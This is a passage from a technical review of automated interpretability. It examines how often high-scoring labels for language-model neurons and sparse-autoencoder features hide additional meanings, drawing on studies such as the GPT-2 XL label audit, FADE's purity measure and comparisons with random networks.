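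The most direct approach is to add labels one at a time and keep each one only if it improves predictions on new passages. For the feature in the earlier example, "cats" would match 70 of 100 new activating passages. Adding "tax law" would match the other 30, while adding "kittens" would match no more, so the method would stop at two labels. The method should also test each added label on inactive passages close to its subject, like those Ma and colleagues use for explanations with several components. Otherwise a label such as "text" could match everything and end the search. Rare meanings would still be hard to detect, because one that accounts for 2% of activity would appear in about two of the 100 passages, too few to distinguish from the scorer's mistakes.

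The same procedure can return no label at all. A researcher could run the pipeline on random sentences, as in PRISM's control, and keep a real label only if it scores higher than most of the control labels. The threshold has to allow for the number of labels tested. If five independent meaningless labels each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. Lowering the chance for each label to 1% reduces the total to about 5%. If no label passes, the researcher can accurately report only that the explainer found no description that works. The feature may still have a consistent trigger, as the feature for some uses of "search" might.

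## How often do high-scoring labels hide several meanings?

No published study appears to have measured what share of high-scoring labels hide another meaning. Individual cases show only that a label can score well and still misdescribe a feature. Quirke and colleagues, for example, looked closely at just one of their features with perfect scores. The nearest evidence is a 2023 audit of neuron labels, which found many errors among the best-scoring ones but did not fully separate hidden meanings from other mistakes.

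### What a direct answer would need

To measure the rate, a researcher would choose a score and a threshold, such as 0.9 on detection, randomly sample features whose labels reach it, and test each one for further meanings. This test should use different passages and a different method from the original scoring, or it could miss the same meanings. The researcher would also have to state in advance how finely to distinguish meanings, because that affects which features count as mixed.

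Tests that could serve as the second step already exist, including the rule Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use to flag polysemantic features. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) groups the image patches that most strongly activate a unit in an image network. One unit's patches split into two visibly different groups, with about 54% and 44% of the total, and most units that could be divided had two or three groups. However, the study's measure of how much the groups differ in meaning depended heavily on the model used to compare them. Across 200 units, the results from two models had a rank correlation of only about 0.21.

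A researcher would also need to know how often the second test is wrong. Suppose 20% of the sampled features are mixed, and the test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 20% of the others. It would then flag

0.9 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 34%

of the features, well above the true share. Running the test on artificial features with known meanings would reveal its error rates and allow a correction. Chance adds further uncertainty, of about nine percentage points either way for a sample of 100.

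### The audit of GPT-2 XL labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the labels that Bills and colleagues had published for GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Those 1,700 labels cover only 0.6% of the model's neurons, so the audit sampled from the method's best results.

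For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one. For the label "color-related words", these sentences would contain words like "violet" and "magenta". The label's precision was the share of these words that activated the neuron. To look for activations the label missed, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to determine whether it fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

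On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64, a coverage of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. The F1 fell to 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, so the real labels carry information. But about a third of the words that fit a label did not activate its neuron, and half of the activating text in the test did not fit the label.

Within this group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help identify the better labels. The score may still be useful across all neurons, because every label in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak in such a narrow range.

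Huang and colleagues explain the gap by the small size of the original test, which used five passages with top activations and five random ones. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of the years it names, but the original test would reveal this only if a random passage contained "2001". If a share q of passages does, the probability is

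1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q.

For a word that appears in one passage in 1,000, that is 0.5%, so the faulty label would nearly always get a perfect score.

Random passages are also unlikely to expose a hidden meaning. In the example corpus, 300 of 1,000,000 passages activate the feature because they are about tax law. If the five top passages are all about cats, the chance that the five random ones include any of those 300 is only about 0.15%.

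### Mistakes and hidden meanings in the audit

In the audit, low precision means that a label is too broad, omits a condition or is wrong. Only low coverage can suggest that the feature has another meaning, and it can also have other causes.

One of these is weak activity, because the audit counts any activation above zero and weak activations are often hard to connect to any concept. The researchers also built the test set from two kinds of sentences rather than sampling text at random. The coverage of 0.50 therefore depends partly on how many of each kind they included, and may not match the share of ordinary activating text that fits the labels.

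Vague wording makes the labels harder to grade. More than 30% of the labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". Another common pattern is a general term followed by a specific one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A reader cannot tell whether this label predicts activity on question marks.

Huang and colleagues read the errors for 100 labels that had missed some activations. In at least six cases, the neuron also responded to the opposite of what the label described. One neuron's label described small or minor changes, but the neuron responded about as strongly to large ones. Whether this counts as a second meaning depends on how broad a label can be, since "the size of a change" would cover both.

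Another neuron was labeled "days of the week" but also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". It tended not to activate on days without "on" before them. It may have a single trigger, roughly "on" followed by a certain kind of name. The label is too narrow because it omits "Google" and "Facebook", and too broad because it includes days that don't follow "on".

In most cases, though, the missed text was unrelated to the label and still formed a coherent concept. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a direct answer, and it supports a rough estimate. Because average coverage was 0.50, at least half of the 300 labels must have missed some activating text. If the 100 labels are typical of those with misses, and more than half of them left out a coherent concept, then more than a quarter of the 300 labels did so.

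But Huang and colleagues do not give an exact count or a rule for what makes a concept coherent. The BERT study showed that people easily find patterns, even in sentences selected using random directions. The estimate applies only to neurons in a 2019 model, with labels from 2023.

The audit also tested whether labels identify the neurons that a model uses for a task. In one of the paper's examples, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers replace a neuron's value with the value it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. Huang and colleagues set up two tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and replaced the values of a growing share of the neurons in a layer or group of layers.

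Replacing neurons chosen for their labels changed the answer about as often as replacing randomly chosen ones. Only neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, and they still did much worse than neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the relevant words. Replacing a single neuron did not change the answer in any task tested. So these labels would be a poor guide for editing the model. But the result is weak evidence about whether the labels hide several meanings, because if a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, changing one may have no effect even if its label is perfect.

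### How FADE grades a label

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) grades each label on four measures, because a single score can hide why a label fails. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini writes the test texts and judges whether text fits a label.

Clarity measures whether text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than ordinary text does. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, so it is 0 if the two sets of activations are indistinguishable and 1 if they don't overlap. Responsiveness uses the same formula on existing sentences. The judge reads 500 sentences, 50 from those that activate the feature most strongly and the rest from lower ranges of activation, and decides whether each fits the label clearly, partly or not at all. The score excludes partial matches.

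Purity uses the same judgements to check whether strong activity is limited to the label's concept. The sentences are put in order from the strongest activation to the weakest, and

purity = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ.

Here pⱼ is the share of the top j sentences that fit the label, and rⱼ is the share of all fitting sentences that rank in the top j. Puri and colleagues call pⱼ precision because they treat the feature as a detector for the label's concept. pⱼ is also the label's coverage at a given level of activity.

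The fourth measure, faithfulness, is about the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50 while the model continues 50 texts, then measure the largest increase in the share of continuations that express the concept.

Of the four, purity is the most relevant to hidden meanings, but it can be high even when a label hides one. Suppose ten sentences activate the feature for cats and tax law, seven about cats and three about tax law, and no other sentence fits the label "cats". If the tax-law sentences have the highest activations, the purity is 0.53. If the ten sentences are ranked in random order, it averages 0.76. If the cat sentences all rank first, it is a perfect 1, because sentences ranked below the last cat sentence don't affect the sum. A second meaning that activates the feature more weakly than the first can therefore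 go unnoticed.

Vague labels can also have high purity. If every sentence fits the label, pⱼ is always 1 and so is the purity. Puri and colleagues accept a label that lists unrelated concepts, as long as it describes everything the feature responds to. A feature with high purity may therefore respond to several concepts.

Puri and colleagues' examples show how the measures separate different problems. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Its purity and responsiveness are high because the strongly activating sentences contain the word, but its clarity is low because most new sentences about belts don't activate it. Another feature responds strongly to "each" and also to many unrelated words, which lowers its clarity and purity. A third feature's label captures its main concept, but its purity is low, which they take as a clear sign of polysemanticity.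 A fourth feature's label is too broad, and its responsiveness and purity are low.

### Do the best scores go with lower purity?

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The labels came from Transluce, a research lab that had trained its explainer on the labels with the best simulation scores. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. In the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than average, and purity was worse than average.

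One neuron's label describes names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna", and has a simulation score of 0.77. Such names do activate the neuron, so the label also scores well on clarity and responsiveness. But its purity is close to zero. Puri and colleagues examined the activating text and found that the neuron also responds to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in computer code.

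A direct study would count hidden mixtures like this one. But the drop in purity among the best-scoring neurons does not show how many of them are mixed. Puri and colleagues wrote new labels for the same neurons, and these had much higher purity with only slightly lower clarity, so some of the low purity must have come from the original labels. The new label for the neuron just described was about the word "is", which is so common that the label would fit many activating sentences by coincidence. This may also have raised the label's purity.

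Their results for Gemma-2-2b allow a comparison between neurons and SAE features in the same layer:

| Features and labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, new labels | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, new labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, new labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
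| SAE with 65,000 features, Neuronpedia labels | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

With the new labels, the smaller SAE's features have higher purity than the neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues attribute the higher purity to SAE features being less mixed. They found a group of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high purity, like the one for "under someone's belt". The main problem with these features seems to be that their labels are too broad, not that the labels hide several meanings.

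But the choice of label affects purity as much as the choice of feature. Switching from the new labels to Neuronpedia's lowers the smaller SAE's purity by 0.09, slightly more than the gap between that SAE and the neurons. The model that writes the labels has an even larger effect. These SAE features had an average purity of 0.35 when a very small Llama model wrote the labels, compared with 0.73 when GPT-4o did. A purity score can therefore be read as a measure of how mixed a feature is only if the label is known to be the best available.

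Results also vary by layer. For neurons in Gemma-2-2b, purity was 0.43 in layer 12 and 0.61 in layer 20. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 neurons from layer 12 by hand and found them highly polysemantic. But they had tuned their labelling method on layer 20, which may account for part of the difference.

### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features from untrained networks score poorly, as they should if a high score means that a feature is a meaningful part of what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on normal Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the learned input vector for each token, and others had random input vectors too. As a control,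 they also gave the normal model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even when the token was repeated.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. In an earlier study that Heap and colleagues cite, scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones.

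A network with random weights can get good scores because it still passes on which word it has read. To check whether features depended on single words, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the activity in its top examples that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t.

Entropy is zero for a feature that is active on only one token and rises as the activity spreads across more tokens. Features from the random networks mostly had low entropy. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. Only the trained networks had some features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they respond to many different words and still have an accurate label.

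The random baseline shows that a high average score for an SAE may come largely from features for single words, which are easy to describe. A feature that responds to one word has a single trigger, so the baseline isn't direct evidence of hidden meanings. But a word can have several meanings. One feature from an untrained network is active on "trainers", and its top examples include tennis coaches, training devices and Asics shoes. Another is active on "papers", including abrasive papers, but its label describes only written and printed documents.

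Trained networks have such features too. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tested SAE features on words with several senses. In SAEs for GPT-2, 18% to 32% of the active features, depending on the layer, did not separate the senses. For Pythia-410M, the range was 19% to 36%. A GPT-2 SAE with four times as many features gave nearly the same result. A direct answer to this section's question needs figures of this kind, which give the share of features at a stated level of detail. But the study did not select features with high-scoring labels, and a label such as "the word 'papers'" would hide nothing from a reader who knows the word has several senses.

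Other studies compare real features with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for random baselines, against 0.90 for trained SAEs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, found that only some of the scores it tested distinguished trained SAEs from both an untrained SAE and random activations. These include the study's own scores, which match features to concepts that people have marked in the images.

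High label scores are more common, though, among features that an SAE learns reliably. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 data from different random starting points. They compared features that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs with features that reappeared in at most 5%. The first group had 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores. Its labels more often described phrases and broader meanings, while 39% of the labels in the second group mentioned substrings. A reliably learned feature could still respond to several things.

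### Evidence that SAE features are less mixed

Several studies suggest that mixtures are less common among SAE features than among neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons were much harder to interpret and were typically active in several unrelated contexts. In a second comparison, of 100 each, the SAE features were again more interpretable on average, and an automated rubric rated their activity as more specific.

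*Jumping Ahead* (2024) asked people more directly whether features had a single meaning. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, or 405 features in total. They saw examples from the full range of activation, so weaker meanings could appear, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was mostly monosemantic. The three types of SAE received similar ratings. Because the question was only whether a feature was "mostly" monosemantic, one that responds to cats 95% of the time and to tax law 5% of the time could reasonably get a "yes".

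*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a similar method for 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters did not know which type of SAE each feature came from. Both this study and *Jumping Ahead* compare SAEs only with other SAEs, so neither can show how SAE features differ from neurons.

*Llama Scope* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate 768 SAE features from 1 (it could not make sense of the feature) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). About 10% were uninterpretable, and a manual check of some of the features was consistent with this. The other 90% did not necessarily have one concept each. The manual checkers did not try to distinguish among ratings from 2 to 5, because they found it hard to separate them clearly.

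*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives each Gemma SAE feature five labels, which are similar to each other. This also suggests less mixing, but the evidence is weak because the labels predicted activity so poorly.

In both the human ratings and the purity results, SAE features tend to be cleaner than neurons. Neither shows how often a high-scoring label for an SAE feature leaves out a meaning, because none of these studies selected SAE features by their label scores.

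### Why the results cannot be combined

The studies differ in what they examined, how they chose it and what they measured:

| Study | Unit | Score threshold | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 300 GPT-2 XL neurons | Simulation score of at least 0.8 | Whether activating text fits the label, with errors for 100 labels read by hand | Coverage 0.50; most missed text formed other coherent concepts |
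| Puri and colleagues | About 100 of 1,000 Llama neurons | Best 10% by simulation score | Purity | Worse than for the whole sample |
| Heap and colleagues | SAE features of trained and random Pythia models | None | Fuzzing, with no test for other meanings | Similar scores in larger models |
| *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* | SAE features of GPT-2 and Pythia-410M | None | Whether features separate the senses of a word | 18–36% do not |
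| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 50 neurons and 50 SAE features | None | Manual inspection | Neurons typically active in several unrelated contexts |
| *Jumping Ahead* | 405 SAE features | None | People judge whether features are mostly monosemantic | Similar for three types of SAE |
| *Llama Scope* | 768 SAE features | None | Ratings by GPT-4o, partly checked by people | About 10% uninterpretable |
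| *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | Neurons and SAE features of four models | None | Similarity of five labels | Most similar for Gemma's SAE features |

Only the first two studies start from high-scoring labels, and both use simulation scores for neurons. Their results may not carry over to labels that score well on detection, which is now the more common scoring method. Paulo and colleagues found that simulation and detection scores agree only loosely, so many of the top labels on one score would not be among the top labels on the other.

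The results also differ in kind, since some are shares of features while coverage and purity are averages over labels. An average coverage of 0.50 could mean that every label misses half of the activating text, in which case all of the labels might hide another meaning. It could also mean that half of the labels miss nothing and the other half miss everything, in which case the labels that miss everything might simply be wrong.

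Even the shares of features aren't directly comparable, because each study uses a different standard for what counts as one meaning. A neuron that responds to both small and large changes counts as an error in the GPT-2 XL audit, but a rater might call it mostly monosemantic. A feature that responds to every sense of "papers" fails the word-sense test, but GPT-4o might give it a 5 for a clear pattern. Such differences also help explain why La Rosa and colleagues found many more mixed image neurons than Mu and Andreas did.

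Figures from three other studies also do not show how often high-scoring labels hide several meanings. Liu and colleagues counted meanings only for the most frequently active neurons, Zhang and Wang's ranking test does not count concepts, and Parkhamchuk and Payne did not use scores to choose the 50 labels they checked.
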